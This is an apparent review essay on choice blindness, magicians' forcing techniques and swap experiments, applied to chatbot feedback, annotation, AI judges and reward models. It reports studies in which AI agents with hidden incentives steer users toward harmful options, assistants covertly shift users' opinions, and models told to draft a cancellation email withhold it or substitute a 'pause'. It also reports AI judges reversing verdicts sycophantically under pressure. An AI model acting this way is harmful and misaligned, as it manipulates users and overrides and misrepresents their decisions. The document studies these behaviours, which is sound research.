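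Before the interruption, the groups caught between 11% and 15% of the swaps. Of the students who had met the incompetent researcher, 44% caught the next swap, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the last swap, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

In a second experiment, with 41 students, the actor sat in the waiting room instead, pretending to be another participant, and either praised or criticized the laboratory. Students who heard criticism caught 25% of the first swaps, while those who heard praise caught none. In a third experiment, 442 people online read a welcome message that made the research team sound more or less experienced, which had a small effect on how often they caught the first swap. In both experiments, the effect had faded by the second swap.

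Drawing on research into how people detect faint signals, Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap gives people a strong or weak sense of error, which they report only if it passes some threshold. People who trust the experimenter set a higher threshold than those who don't, and put their doubts down to their own mistakes. A lower threshold should also produce more false alarms, in which people reject a picture they really did choose. False alarms rose in the last two experiments, from 0.4% to 2.9% and from 2.4% to 3.9%, but not in the first. If the students had only been looking harder, false alarms should not have increased.

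This account makes the dispute over covert detection less clear-cut. Someone who faintly senses that the picture is wrong but decides she must be misremembering has neither clearly noticed the swap nor clearly missed it. Researchers may classify her differently depending on how they ask about it.

Guided interviews also change how much people report. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin and others used an interview technique that helps people retrace how they made a decision. According to Marchant and colleagues, participants detected 80% of the swaps with the interview and 33% without it. Many people must therefore have remembered enough of their choice to recognise the mismatch. The interview might have helped them notice it or made them willing to mention what they had already noticed, but it is impossible to tell which from these figures.

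### Less confidence in answers they never gave

*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found signs of doubt in people who raised no objection when their political answers were reversed. The study had two versions, both run in Argentina around the 2015 presidential election. In the Buenos Aires version, magicians posing as researchers asked 56 people to fill in a questionnaire, then secretly swapped it for one with some answers reversed. People noticed something wrong with 40% of the reversed answers they were asked to defend, and always blamed themselves.

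The 3,106 people who completed the online version marked how far they agreed with twelve statements. The site then showed them four of their answers again. For most participants, it had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, then said whether they wanted to change it. They left 55% of the 4,848 reversed answers unchanged.

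The researchers examined 816 people who had corrected neither of their two reversed answers. Of these, 60% were less confident in the reversed answers than in their real ones. Part of that gap could arise because the site always placed reversed answers near the middle of the scale, where people tend to be less confident. In a second comparison that allowed for this, average confidence was 74 in reversed answers that people had let stand and 80 in real answers that were similarly close to the middle.

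Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection, but by "unconscious" they mean only that people behaved as though they were unaware of the change. Someone who noticed the change but didn't bother to correct it would look the same in the data. Confidence could also fall without any detection, conscious or not, if a participant read the answer on the screen, thought about the issue again, and found that she didn't quite agree with it, but never suspected that the answer wasn't hers.

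Even so, people's original opinions still had some effect on their responses after they had let the wrong answer stand, which fits poorly with the idea that they had simply forgotten what they thought. Asking users how confident they are might therefore catch some errors they don't correct. However, the jam tasters were no less confident after an unnoticed swap, and a gap of six points on a hundred-point scale is too small to identify individual wrong answers.

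### Forgetting and not caring

The recall test by Sagana and colleagues shows that forgetting cannot fully explain the results for altered ratings seen two seconds later, but forgetting may matter more with other material or longer delays. People tested at Tübingen were much worse at picking out swaps between unfamiliar faces than between colour photographs with varied content, and some earlier experiments left days between the choice and the swap. A chatbot user who returns to a long conversation to explain a rating she gave last week is closer to those conditions.

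Better evidence supports the idea that people let swaps pass when they don't much mind which option they get. In both Tübingen experiments, people were more likely to report a swap when they had been confident in their choice. Confidence made much less difference to which swaps they could identify afterwards, which suggests that when they were unsure of a choice, they sometimes noticed the swap but didn't mention it. One participant called a choice fifty-fifty while explaining the wrong picture, and later marked that pair as swapped.

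Strong preferences also help people catch swaps. In an experiment by Somerville and McGowan, cited by Grassi and colleagues, children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of swaps. In Argentina, government supporters were better than opposition voters at catching reversals on welfare programmes and the distribution of wealth, while opposition voters were better on accusations of corruption. Each side did best on the issues central to its own politics. Raffle tickets worth up to 50 euros made no detectable difference at Tübingen, though participants in both groups already said they were highly motivated.

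Not caring can't explain everything, however. After people let a swap pass, their explanations and later choices often don't follow the new option, which suggests that they hadn't changed their minds. In *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making*, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) studied swapped choices about investments and pensions. Among the responses from people who had not detected the swap, 62% kept to the initial preference and 20% implied a clear change. In Argentina, the experimenters reversed some of people's answers and told them at the end that their answers put them closer to the candidate they opposed. None of the 56 people interviewed in the street changed their voting intention, and online 5% did, about the same as the 3.9% in a group with no reversals.

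Nor does indifference fit the many people who argued against their own strongly held moral opinions in the Swedish survey.

### What holds under every explanation

The evidence points to several reasons why swaps go unreported. Some people notice but keep quiet, some don't check, and some barely preferred the option they chose. The proportions seem to depend on the material, the procedure and how much people trust whoever is running it. The low detection rates in the early studies are therefore poor estimates of how often people don't know what they chose.

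These explanations have much the same consequence for someone reading a chatbot's feedback records. A user who never checked which answer the system recorded, or who has forgotten her choice, leaves the error in place and may write a comment that fits it. A user who notices the error may also leave it uncorrected or write a dishonest comment. At Tübingen, eight of the ten people who never objected said that they had given reasons for the wrong picture. When a user hardly preferred either answer, a fluent comment can make her preference look firm. So a reader can't be sure from a user's silence or a good reason that she chose the recorded answer, or that she clearly preferred it.

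Chatbot users may also have less incentive to object than laboratory participants. Correcting a rating takes effort and usually gets them nothing, and a user who thinks she clicked the wrong button may just move on to her next question.

The explanations matter when a company decides how to collect better feedback. A visible way to correct a recorded pick would help users who notice an error but would otherwise let it go. Those who don't check would need to see the chosen answer again and confirm it, though some errors would still get through, as they did with Vogel's warned participants. For users who don't much care, the form could offer "no real preference" as an answer, so that they don't have to invent a preference.

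## Forcing: steering a choice while the chooser feels free

If a form shows users their recorded pick and asks them to confirm it, the form can only catch errors that arise after the pick. If something steered a user towards that answer beforehand, the record is correct, and she will recognise the pick as hers and confirm it. Magicians produce this situation with techniques they call forces. A typical force leaves the spectator holding the card the magician had planned for her, convinced that she could have ended up with any other.

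Pailhès, Rensink and Kuhn, in *A Psychologically Based Taxonomy of Magicians’ Forcing Techniques* (2020), set two conditions for a successful force. The technique must affect either what the spectator decides or what she ends up with, and she must feel free in her choice and in control of the result. A sales pitch doesn't qualify, because customers know what the salesperson wants. A trick with a marked deck doesn't qualify either, because the spectator chooses freely and the magician only finds out which card she took. Cognitive forcing functions, which make users think before they accept an AI's answer, are unrelated despite the name.

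### Decision forces and outcome forces

The taxonomy sorts forces by what the magician manipulates. With a decision force, he makes the spectator more likely to pick a particular item. He might ask for a two-digit number between 10 and 50 with two different odd digits. Only eight numbers qualify, though the choice sounds wide, and most people think of 37. Other decision forces make one card easier to see or reach, or plant an idea. In a force by the British mentalist Derren Brown, the performer sketches a diamond shape and little 3s in the air while talking. In a test, 18% of people named the three of diamonds, compared with about 2% expected by chance.

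With an outcome force, the spectator chooses freely but her choice doesn't affect the result. The simplest examples use arithmetic, such as asking her to think of a number, double it, add ten, halve the total and subtract the original number. For any starting number n, the answer is (2n + 10)/2 − n = 5.

Pailhès and her co-authors count the swaps in choice blindness experiments as outcome forces too. A swap leaves a mismatch that the person could notice if she checked. With a decision force, the spectator gets exactly the card she picked, so neither a good memory nor careful checking would tell her that anything had happened. But decision forces often fail, so the magician needs a second trick ready, while an outcome force delivers the planned item every time.

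### Four cards in a row

The position force is a decision force that needs no sleight of hand. The magician lays four cards face down in a row and asks the spectator to push one towards him. Most people are right-handed, and the third card from their left is the easiest for the right hand to reach. People also tend to avoid the ends of a row when the items look the same.

Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, tested the force on two groups of 100 people in a university cafeteria. Overall, 52% took the third card, about twice the 25% expected by chance. In an online survey, 91 magicians estimated the success rate at 57% on average, close to the actual rate.

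The wording of the request strongly affected how many people took the third card. The experimenter asked some participants to push a card towards her and told the others to choose a card and then push it. In the second experiment, in which everyone had to use their right hand, 60% of those told to push took the third card, compared with 36% of those told to choose. Reminding people that they were making a decision removed about two-thirds of the effect, measured against chance. In the first experiment, the effect was also weaker after the reminder among people who used their right hand.

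Participants who took the third card felt as free as those who took another, and they had little idea that it was the most popular. In the first experiment, those who took it guessed that 40% of people would do the same, when 55% did. Those who took one of the other cards guessed on average that 38% would choose the same card as they had, although each of those cards attracted only about 15%.

But participants weren't completely unaware of the influence. In the second experiment, the more deliberate a decision felt, the less likely the person was to have taken the third card. People who took a different card often said they had first thought of taking the third and then changed their minds, so they had noticed the impulse even if they didn't know where it came from.

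The backs of four playing cards give people no reason to prefer one, so this experiment shows the effect of position at its strongest. Someone who cares which of two chatbot answers is better has a reason to consider the less convenient one too. But when the two seem equally good, her choice is more like the one people made in the cafeteria.

### Showing one card for longer

In *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?* (Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues, 2013), a professional magician tried two other decision forces on 31 people in a shopping mall. In the visual force, he flipped through the deck, asked the spectator to pick a card by eye, and let one card show slightly longer than the rest. In the classic force, he held out the deck and timed his movements so that the planned card met her fingers as she reached for one. The visual force worked on 14 spectators and the classic force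 on 17. When a force failed, the magician located the card by sleight of hand, so the trick still appeared to succeed.

After each trick, he asked the spectator how freely she had chosen. On a scale from 0 (completely free) to 1 (forced), the average rating was 0.14 when a force had worked and 0.11 when it had failed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ratings for two further tricks without forcing were not significantly different either.

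With only 31 spectators, the experiment could have missed a small difference. The spectators were also talking to the magician himself during his show, and may have kept quiet out of politeness, as people could have in the swap experiments.

In a laboratory version with no magician in the room, twenty people watched videos of a deck being riffled. Each video showed about 49 cards, for an average of 82 milliseconds per card. People chose the card visible longest in 21% of trials, about ten times the chance rate. They rated their freedom at 0.46 on average, much lower than the people in the mall did. Shalom and colleagues suggest that people trust their own actions more in a normal human interaction, but less pressure to be polite would also explain the gap.

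The researchers used the videos to measure how much influence went unnoticed. Differences in duration below 120 milliseconds did not affect which card people chose. Between 120 and 200 milliseconds, a card's chance of being chosen rose almost tenfold, to about 10%, while people felt no less free. People chose cards shown for more than 200 milliseconds even more often, but reported feeling forced.

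Some participants were much better than others at telling when the longer exposure or a card's place at the end of the deck had influenced them. Seven of the 20 did fairly well on both, and five did hardly better than chance on either. On average, a person's forced choice would have a higher "forced" rating than one of their unforced choices about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So a report of feeling free is only weak evidence about whether a person was steered.

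The success of a force also depends heavily on the setting. Pailhès and Kuhn's review *Mind control trick* reports success rates for the visual force from 30% to 98%, depending on whether people saw it live or on a computer.

### Free decisions that change nothing

In the criss-cross force, an outcome force, the planned card starts on top of the deck. The spectator lifts off as many cards as she likes and puts them on the table. The magician lays the rest of the deck crosswise on top of them and asks her a question to pass the time. He then raises the upper packet and invites her to take her card from the top of the lower one. It is the card that started on top of the deck, but she remembers it as the card she cut to.

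Most participants in an experiment on this force did not realise that their cut had made no difference. People noticed the force more often when the magician left out the cross, and they seemed to remember the odd procedure as the familiar one of cutting to a card. Magicians commonly believe that the trick works because the question and the pause make people lose track of the packets, but the experiment suggested that this was not the critical factor.

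Magicians are also wrong about a force used in a classic five-card trick. The performer's patter is supposed to make the spectator suspicious of the other cards so that she picks the four of hearts. Only 13% of people took that card after hearing the patter, compared with 41% after a simpler reverse-psychology instruction. So even people who influence choices for a living can be wrong about what influences those choices, as we would expect from Nisbett and Wilson's account.

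Equivoque, also called the magician's choice, relies on an ambiguous request. Suppose there are four cards on the table and the magician wants the spectator to end up with the third. He asks her to touch two. If the third card is one of them, he removes the other two. If it isn't, he removes the pair she touched. Two cards remain, including the third, and he asks her to touch one. If she touches the third card, he removes the other one; otherwise, he removes the card she touched. He never says "choose" or "keep", so he can decide after each touch whether to treat it as a selection or a rejection.

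In *The Magician's Choice*, Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn first tried this on 101 people. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated how free they felt to touch the cards they wanted at 80 on average, and how much impact they thought their choices had on the final card at 53. None of them worked out the trick. Their impact ratings were no lower when the magician treated one touch as a selection and the other as a rejection than when he treated both alike. In a second experiment, 50 people went through the procedure three times in a row. Their impact ratings stayed much the same, although they felt somewhat less free each time. Earlier experiments by the same laboratory found average control ratings of 45 for the criss-cross force and 82 for the position force.

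The spectator's touches had no effect on which card she got, but a third experiment suggests that the rating of 53 overstates the illusion. In it, 84 people touched slips of paper with the names of holiday destinations, and everyone ended up with Paris. About half went through equivoque. The experimenter told the rest at the start that they would get Paris, then asked them to touch some slips anyway. The average impact rating was 62 for those who went through equivoque and 44 for those who knew the result in advance. People apparently give ratings above zero even when told they have no say, so the 18-point gap is a better measure of what equivoque adds.

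The comparison group's ratings were high partly because 11 of its 44 members forgot what the experimenter had told them. They were surprised when she revealed a written prediction that they would choose Paris, and they tended to agree that they had chosen it themselves. Only one of them had touched Paris last. The researchers suspect that receiving the slip and then reading "You will choose Paris" led people to misremember what had happened.

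Believing they had chosen Paris did not make people like it more. Its average liking score was 68 out of 100 after equivoque and 72 in the comparison group. The Lund group, by contrast, found that people came to prefer faces they wrongly believed they had chosen. One possible reason for the difference is that the Lund participants had to explain their supposed choice, while these participants did not.

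Something like equivoque can happen with chatbot feedback, even when no one intends a trick. A user freely clicks thumbs-down, but someone at the company later decides whether to record it as a rejection of the facts, the tone or the chatbot's refusal to do what she asked.

### A machine that tells people what they think

A sham mind-reading machine can assign people an attitude instead of a card. In *Emulating future neurotechnology using magic* (2023), Olson and colleagues used magic tricks to convince 59 people that a fake brain-reading device could detect their preferences and deep-seated attitudes. The device then gave each person random positive or negative feedback about their supposed attitude toward charity.

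Around 80% of participants offered explanations for the result, whichever one they had received. Their stated attitudes also moved towards it, but the amount they donated did not change. They may have accepted the result mainly as a description of themselves, or given answers that fitted an impressive machine's output.

Chatbots that remember earlier conversations can also tell users what they seem to like. A user's agreement with such a summary is weak evidence that it is accurate, just as a comment that fits a displayed rating is weak evidence for the rating. However, a summary based on real conversations is often right, and users may trust a chatbot less than an apparent brain scanner.

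### Chatbots with a hidden target

An AI can also use forcing techniques in conversation. In *I made the choice, did I?* (2026), Wen and colleagues had an AI steer people towards a preset target while they designed a virtual-reality environment. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) describes how the AI narrowed the options through successive questions, reframed what people said, used ambiguity and had fallback strategies. Participants nevertheless reported relatively high agency. They may still have noticed the steering, since people can feel that a decision is their own while knowing that their adviser prefers one option.

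Some designers openly recommend forcing to make chatbots more engaging. In *Would you be impressed*, Siskind, Nichols and Gomez (2024) list it among ten principles from stage magic and describe it as controlling an interaction while the audience has the illusion of control. They built a conversation for a small social robot around all ten, and people who evaluated it preferred it to an ordinary one. The conversation combined everything from jokes to emotional appeals, so the result doesn't show what forcing contributed. It does suggest that people may like a conversation more because of the techniques used to manage them.

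*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a better test of whether users endorse an AI that is working against them. In the experiment, 233 people received hypothetical scenarios about either purchases or emotional problems. Each scenario described a user's situation and offered four options, one that suited her needs and three that would harm her. For a purchase, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that exceeded the budget and one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed it. Participants rated all four options, talked to an AI for at least ten turns and then rated the options again.

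All the AIs ran on GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time. The neutral AI had instructions to act in the user's interest. The two manipulative AIs had a hidden incentive to promote a particular harmful option, and one of them also had a list of established psychological tactics. The list made little difference to how often people moved to a harmful option.

In the purchase scenarios, people who talked to the manipulative agent without the list switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the neutral agent. The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36% instead, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is large either way. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42% and 13%.

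Most people still found the manipulative agent helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 87% did, compared with 98% for the neutral agent. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 86% and 87%, so a company could hardly have told the two agents apart from those ratings alone.

Sabour and colleagues take these ratings as a sign that people were largely unaware of the manipulation. That doesn't quite follow, because a customer can find a shop assistant helpful and still suspect him of working on commission. In the purchase scenarios, 13% of people who talked to the agent without the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 29% of those whose agent had the list. The researchers hadn't asked about hidden motives, so others may have had suspicions they didn't mention. The helpfulness ratings are troubling even if many people were suspicious, since a user who suspects an agent but rates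 it highly still gives the company a misleading endorsement.

An AI can also shift opinions while helping someone write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant secretly instructed to suggest text favouring one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards. Many did not notice the assistant's slant or its effect on them.

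The suggestions may have persuaded people directly, or people may have come to believe what they had just written. Either way, someone who accepts a suggested sentence endorses it in practice by putting it under her own name. A record of accepted suggestions would therefore include opinions the assistant helped create.

### What "I decided this myself" can establish

Toida separates three things people might mean when they call a choice their own: they made the decision, they could have picked something else, and nobody guided them. Someone who took the third card in the cafeteria can truthfully make the first two claims, because she compared the cards and pushed one, and nothing stopped her from pushing another.

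The claim that nobody guided her is harder to support. She saw only one arrangement of the cards, so she can't know whether their position influenced her choice. Researchers can detect the influence by comparing many people's choices with what they would expect by chance. If position had no effect, about 25 people in 100 would take the third card, but 52 did. Roughly 27 of them therefore took it because of where it lay, and the other 25 might have taken it anyway, but neither the researchers nor the people themselves can tell who belongs to which group.

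A user may therefore say "I decided this myself" whether or not her choice was steered. Asking her afterward to think harder about her reasons will not reveal which it was, although encouraging her to think before she chooses may weaken the influence, as it did in the cafeteria. A report of feeling steered is worth taking seriously, but the lack of one is little evidence against influences too subtle to notice.

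An influenced choice can still be what the person wanted. Every list of options has some order, and every adviser has to mention something first, so if influence alone disqualified a choice, hardly any choices would count as real preferences. The cafeteria participants presumably had no preference among identical card backs, so the force settled a choice they didn't care about. A spectator who touches Paris at every step of equivoque gets the destination she picked, even though she would have got it whatever she touched.

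To show that an influence overrode a preference, researchers need independent evidence of what the person wanted. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, each scenario spelled out the user's needs, and participants rated the options before the conversation. This evidence is imperfect because participants were playing a part and would not have to pay for the tracker or live with the advice. But it helps distinguish harmful influence from helpful influence. The neutral agent also influenced participants, who switched to the option that suited the user best in 32% of the purchase cases, compared with 5% for the manipulative agent without the list of tactics.

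Another approach is to tell people about the influence and see whether they still stand by what they did. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults chat for a month with a companion bot called Day, which had a hidden goal for each conversation. At the end, the researchers revealed the goals. Some participants felt empowered, while others were disenchanted. Some had already felt pushed when the bot kept pressing them on a subject. Their reactions to the disclosure show that people can judge the same kind of steering differently once they know about it, but they don't settle whether the conversations had been good for them.

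Even harmless influence can be a problem for a company collecting feedback. Suppose the car buyer thought the two answers about the timing belt were equally good and picked A because it came first. She lost nothing by her own standards, and she would be right to say the decision was hers. But the company would still record her click as a vote that A was the better answer.

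## Swap tests on chatbot answers

A swap falsifies the record of a choice that someone made freely, unlike a force, which steers the choice but leaves the record correct. Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* applies the swap to the job of paid annotators, who compare chatbot answers for training. It contains three experiments: one on people, one on AI models that judge answers in their place, and one on the effect of wrong labels on a reward model.

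For the first, Wu recruited 50 fluent English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person read 20 short conversations between a stranger and a chatbot and, for each one, clicked the better of two possible replies. The conversations came from the Anthropic dataset described earlier, and the replies were at most 500 characters, or a few sentences.

After ten of the twenty choices, a new page appeared within a second. It showed a single reply, told the participant they had chosen it as the better one, and asked why. On four of those ten pages, the reply shown was the one they had rejected. The page didn't label the reply A or B, and the other reply was no longer visible. The form blocked copying and pasting and didn't accept reasons that were too short, too repetitive or not in English.

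Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected. The 9% rate is lower than the 13% in the first face study, even though a written reply contains facts and phrases that a reader could recognise. Some of the replies may have been hard to tell apart. Wu required only that the two texts in a pair differ by more than about a tenth, measured by the number of character changes needed to turn one into the other. Grassi and colleagues list similarity among the things that make a swap easy to miss, because a person who only vaguely remembers her choice may mistake the substitute for the original.

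### What the reasons were about

Text has an advantage over faces for this kind of research because two replies usually differ in content that a comment can mention, so raters can often tell which reply a participant was writing about. Wu's raters sorted the 200 comments into four groups.

| What the comment referred to | Swaps | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
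| The reply the person had picked | 69 | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| The reply on the screen | 42 | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The person who praised the list of steps had picked a reply without one, then was shown a reply that had one. The list can't have caused the pick, so the comment is confabulation in the strict sense, as when the man said he chose a blonde woman for her dark hair. Wu's first round of coding labeled every comment that didn't mention the swap "confabulated", which would be 91% of them. By the stricter test, 21% of the comments are confabulated.

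The comment about Columbus, by contrast, fits the reply the participant had picked, which was no longer on the page. She may have settled on her reason while comparing the two replies and typed it without reading the page, or this may be a case of covert detection. Either way, she remembered something about her pick, and her comment describes that pick better than the record does. This doesn't show that the extra detail made her choose it, for the reason given earlier about the participant who mentioned a smile.

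More than a third of the comments contradicted the record they were attached to, so someone who compared them with the two replies could have seen that something was wrong. This result is more hopeful for written feedback than the headline figure suggests. But the largest group of comments would fit almost any reply, so comparing them with the replies would not reveal a problem.

The exact shares depend on the language models that classified the comments. Four models first sorted them without knowing which had been classed as detections. Three more then rechecked the comments assigned to the reply on the screen and moved 13 of them elsewhere. If all 13 had started in that group, it shrank from 55 to 42, so the recheck changed nearly a quarter of its original classifications. The other groups weren't rechecked this way, so any mistakes there would have remained. Wu reports checking all the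 classifications by hand, yet also says that validation by people would strengthen the result. It is hard to tell which reply a comment is about when both cover the same ground, and I would not rely on the difference between 21% and, say, 27%.

### What the 91% measures

Wu's experiment tested what happens after a preference is recorded, when someone sees what the system says they picked and has a chance to object. The result does not mean that 91% of the preferences used for training are unreliable. The system recorded each click before it swapped anything, and in ordinary annotation that click is the label, so the swap did not make the label less accurate. The result also may not mean that 91% of wrong labels go unnoticed.

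The second reading is more accurate, but it assumes that annotators normally get such a page, when many only click. Those who work on professional platforms often keep both answers in view, as Wu acknowledges, and people have much less to remember when they can see both the reply they picked and the one they supposedly picked. Having to write a reason might also have opposing effects, because it makes people reread the reply but pressures them to produce something the form will accept.

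Wu counted a swap as detected only when the comment said explicitly that the reply shown was not the one selected. If a participant wrote that the reply was vague and unhelpful, under a heading that presented it as the one she had judged better, Wu did not count the swap as detected. The Lund group had counted any sign at the time that a participant thought something was wrong. The 9% and the 13% therefore measure slightly different things, and the looser rule could only have raised Wu's figure.

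Participants also had no stake in the answers. That is fine for studying annotation, since many annotators have no stake either, but it makes the result harder to apply to the woman buying a car, who asked the question herself and may spend money based on the answer. She would presumably remember a firm "yes" about the timing belt better than a stranger would.

The setting gave people no reason for suspicion either. Marchant and colleagues found that people report more swaps when the surroundings seem unreliable, and Wu's form worked smoothly. Some crowdworkers may also have noticed a swap and kept quiet. Wu admitted only people with a 95% approval rate on earlier work, and someone whose income depends on that rate may not want to report what looks like her own misclick.

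Wu gives a range of 86.2% to 94.2% for the share of undetected swaps, which matches the standard formula for 200 independent trials. But the 200 swaps came from only 50 people, and 11 of them made all 18 detections. If every swap had independently had a 9% chance of detection, about 34 people would have caught none. The actual number was 39, so the detections were only somewhat clustered. Treating each person as one observation widens the margin of error from four percentage points to five or six, depending on how the 18 detections were spread among the 11 people. The results still don't support the idea that most people object, but the wider margin makes fine comparisons with other studies pointless.

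Wu concludes that the way companies ask for preferences partly creates the preferences that enter RLHF. Slovic's evidence supports this, and it may well be right, but a failure to object to a swap is not evidence that someone had no preference to begin with. To test that, Wu would have needed to show the same pairs again, with or without a swap in between, as Johansson and colleagues did with faces. Wu lists whether preferences are stable over repeated tests as a question for later work.

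### Swaps in a user's own conversation

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the human study. No one seems to have published the test that would matter most for chatbot users either, in which a person picks between two answers to their own question and then sees the answer they rejected recorded as their pick.

The closest study is *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), which swapped something users had asked for rather than something they had chosen. Yang had 360 Americans play an investor who backs a startup. They picked their strongest reasons for supporting it, used an AI assistant to write a letter recommending it to other potential investors, and sent the letter. In the story, the main investor then pulled out most of the money. Every participant decided to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling the investment.

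For 60 of the participants who asked for a cancellation letter, the assistant wrote one that requested only a suspension. The full letter appeared in the chat, with no note that it differed from their request. They could send it, ask for changes or not send it. Forty-five sent it unchanged, seven asked for a correction and then sent a proper cancellation, and eight sent nothing. In another group of 60, the assistant wrote the cancellation letter as requested, and 53 sent it.

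It is hard to say how many of the 45 missed the change. When asked afterwards what they finally wanted, 34 said suspension, as their letter did. But 26 of the 60 people who had received the right letter also said suspension, so the story itself made many people waver. Some participants probably read the substitute and liked it better. The other 11 said they wanted to cancel, after sending a letter that didn't say so. They come closest in the study to defending the wrong photograph, but Yang asked them only after they had sent the letter, and so can't tell what they understood when they sent it.

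People who got the substituted letter were no more likely than those who got the right one to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision or tried to change their mind. Participants whose assistant argued openly did feel that. This fits the swap experiments, in which people mostly don't look for a change they have no reason to expect.

The story was scripted and the money was pretend, and nobody had first seen a correct letter and chosen it. Still, pressing "send" on a draft is one of the most common ways users endorse a chatbot's work. Here, an observer could conclude from it that the user was content with the letter, but not that the letter carried out her decision.

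Models sometimes make such swaps themselves. In another of Yang's studies, six models helped a company founder prepare to list the company on the stock market. The founder then decided to stay private and asked for an email telling the board so. Over 90 runs, the models wrote the requested email in nine, withheld it in 45, and in 36 wrote an email announcing a pause or a delay instead. A user can therefore receive the kind of document they asked for with the wrong decision in it. All of the runs used a single script, chosen because it set the founder's new decision against everything that came before it, so these rates don't measure how often this happens in everyday use.

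Users may find such changes harder to notice as time passes, because they forget which sentences were their own. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) found in a preregistered experiment with 184 people that users misremember which content they created with an AI and which they created without one.

### AI judges

If people are poor at defending their own verdicts, developers might have a language model compare the answers instead, as many already do. Wu tested fifteen models from eight companies this way. Each model compared 200 pairs from the same dataset, explained each choice, and then received a second message in the same conversation.

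In one version, this message calmly congratulated the model on preferring the reply it had rejected. Most models corrected the mistake. Nine of the fifteen accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of cases, although the worst accepted it in about a third. In another version, the message stated the model's choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median acceptance rate for this version was 91.4%.

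Only the first of these two figures measures something like choice blindness. In the second, the message correctly stated the model's earlier choice, so the model was not mistaken about what it had chosen. It changed its verdict because the user disagreed, which is sycophancy. The practical consequence for a developer is much the same, because an AI judge's agreement means little if the person supervising it has revealed which answer she likes.

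The models did well on the calm version because their own explanation was still in the conversation, a few lines above the false claim. When Wu removed the explanation and left only the choice, four models accepted the false attribution significantly more often, and acceptance could rise from near zero to over 50%. Wu infers that the models had been matching text rather than monitoring themselves.

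The models do seem to catch swaps by matching text, but I am less sure that this counts against them. A clerk who checks the file before signing does the same, and we would want her to. A person in a swap experiment has only her memory, while the model had a transcript. The result does show that the safeguard depends on the transcript, so a company that strips out a judge's reasoning to save space or money may leave the judge unable to catch a wrong record.

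The study also has some smaller problems. Because of a coding error, two of the fifteen models got a message that combined pressure with a false attribution, so only thirteen were tested on pressure alone. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models tested, also classified whether each reply counted as acceptance. A second model checked these classifications and matched about 96% of them on the calm trials, which is reassuring. None of the fifteen was a leading model of late 2026.

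Work on questions with right answers gives similar results. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, told them what another model had supposedly answered, and let them answer again. They mostly tested Gemma 3, a small model from Google. It changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had hidden it. Seeing the answer also raised the probability the model gave to it, even without new information. This at least superficially resembles the Lund group's finding that people come to like what they believe they chose.

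To find out whether the model was just copying, Kumaran and colleagues ran what was in effect a swap test. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task easy enough that it should always be right, and then replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed this wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% for its real answer. So it was not copying blindly, but it kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time, averaged across trials with good advice, bad advice and no advice.

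Two other studies tampered with text while a model was still producing it. One, *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026), edited the reasoning that models write out before they answer. The models detected the edits with only modest accuracy, and did about as well with other models' reasoning as with their own. If they had special access to what they had "thought", they should have done better with their own. This supports Wu's reading that models detect edits from the text on the page.

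In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) asked nineteen open models simple factual questions and, each time a model wrote "the", replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf" or "canoe". Most of the replies became muddled. Between 1% and 46% of them, depending on the model, mentioned that a word was out of place. These tended to explain it as a typo, a joke or a slip in the user's question, and one included an apology for writing "rowboat" instead of the intended "That's all!" Fewer than one in a thousand replies said that a word had been substituted.

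The models' striking resemblance to people who explain a choice they never made is easy to overrate. A typo is a sensible explanation for a stray word, and outside interference is a far-fetched one. In all nineteen models, words after a substitution became harder to predict, which Cetoli describes as the model registering the change. But any system that predicts text will do worse after a nonsense word, so I read even less into this than into the wider pupils at Tübingen. The models were also small enough to run on one graphics card, and larger ones might do better.

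An AI judge used in place of a human annotator can be better at catching a wrong record, but only if it can see its earlier reasoning and nobody pressures it.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu's third experiment tested how wrong labels in the training data affect reward models. Wu trained models on the same dataset after reversing 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random, and compared them with models trained on the original labels. The test pairs were unchanged.

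One measure was the margin, the average gap between the scores of the answers people had chosen and those they had rejected. A wide margin gives later training a strong push towards the preferred answer. Wu fitted a curve to the results and estimates that the margin halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and when 32.6% were reversed for Gemma 2, which has 2 billion. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more error, but these two differ in design as well as size, and both are small next to the reward models that companies use. The 32.6% estimate also falls between 30% and 50%, a range in which Wu trained no models.

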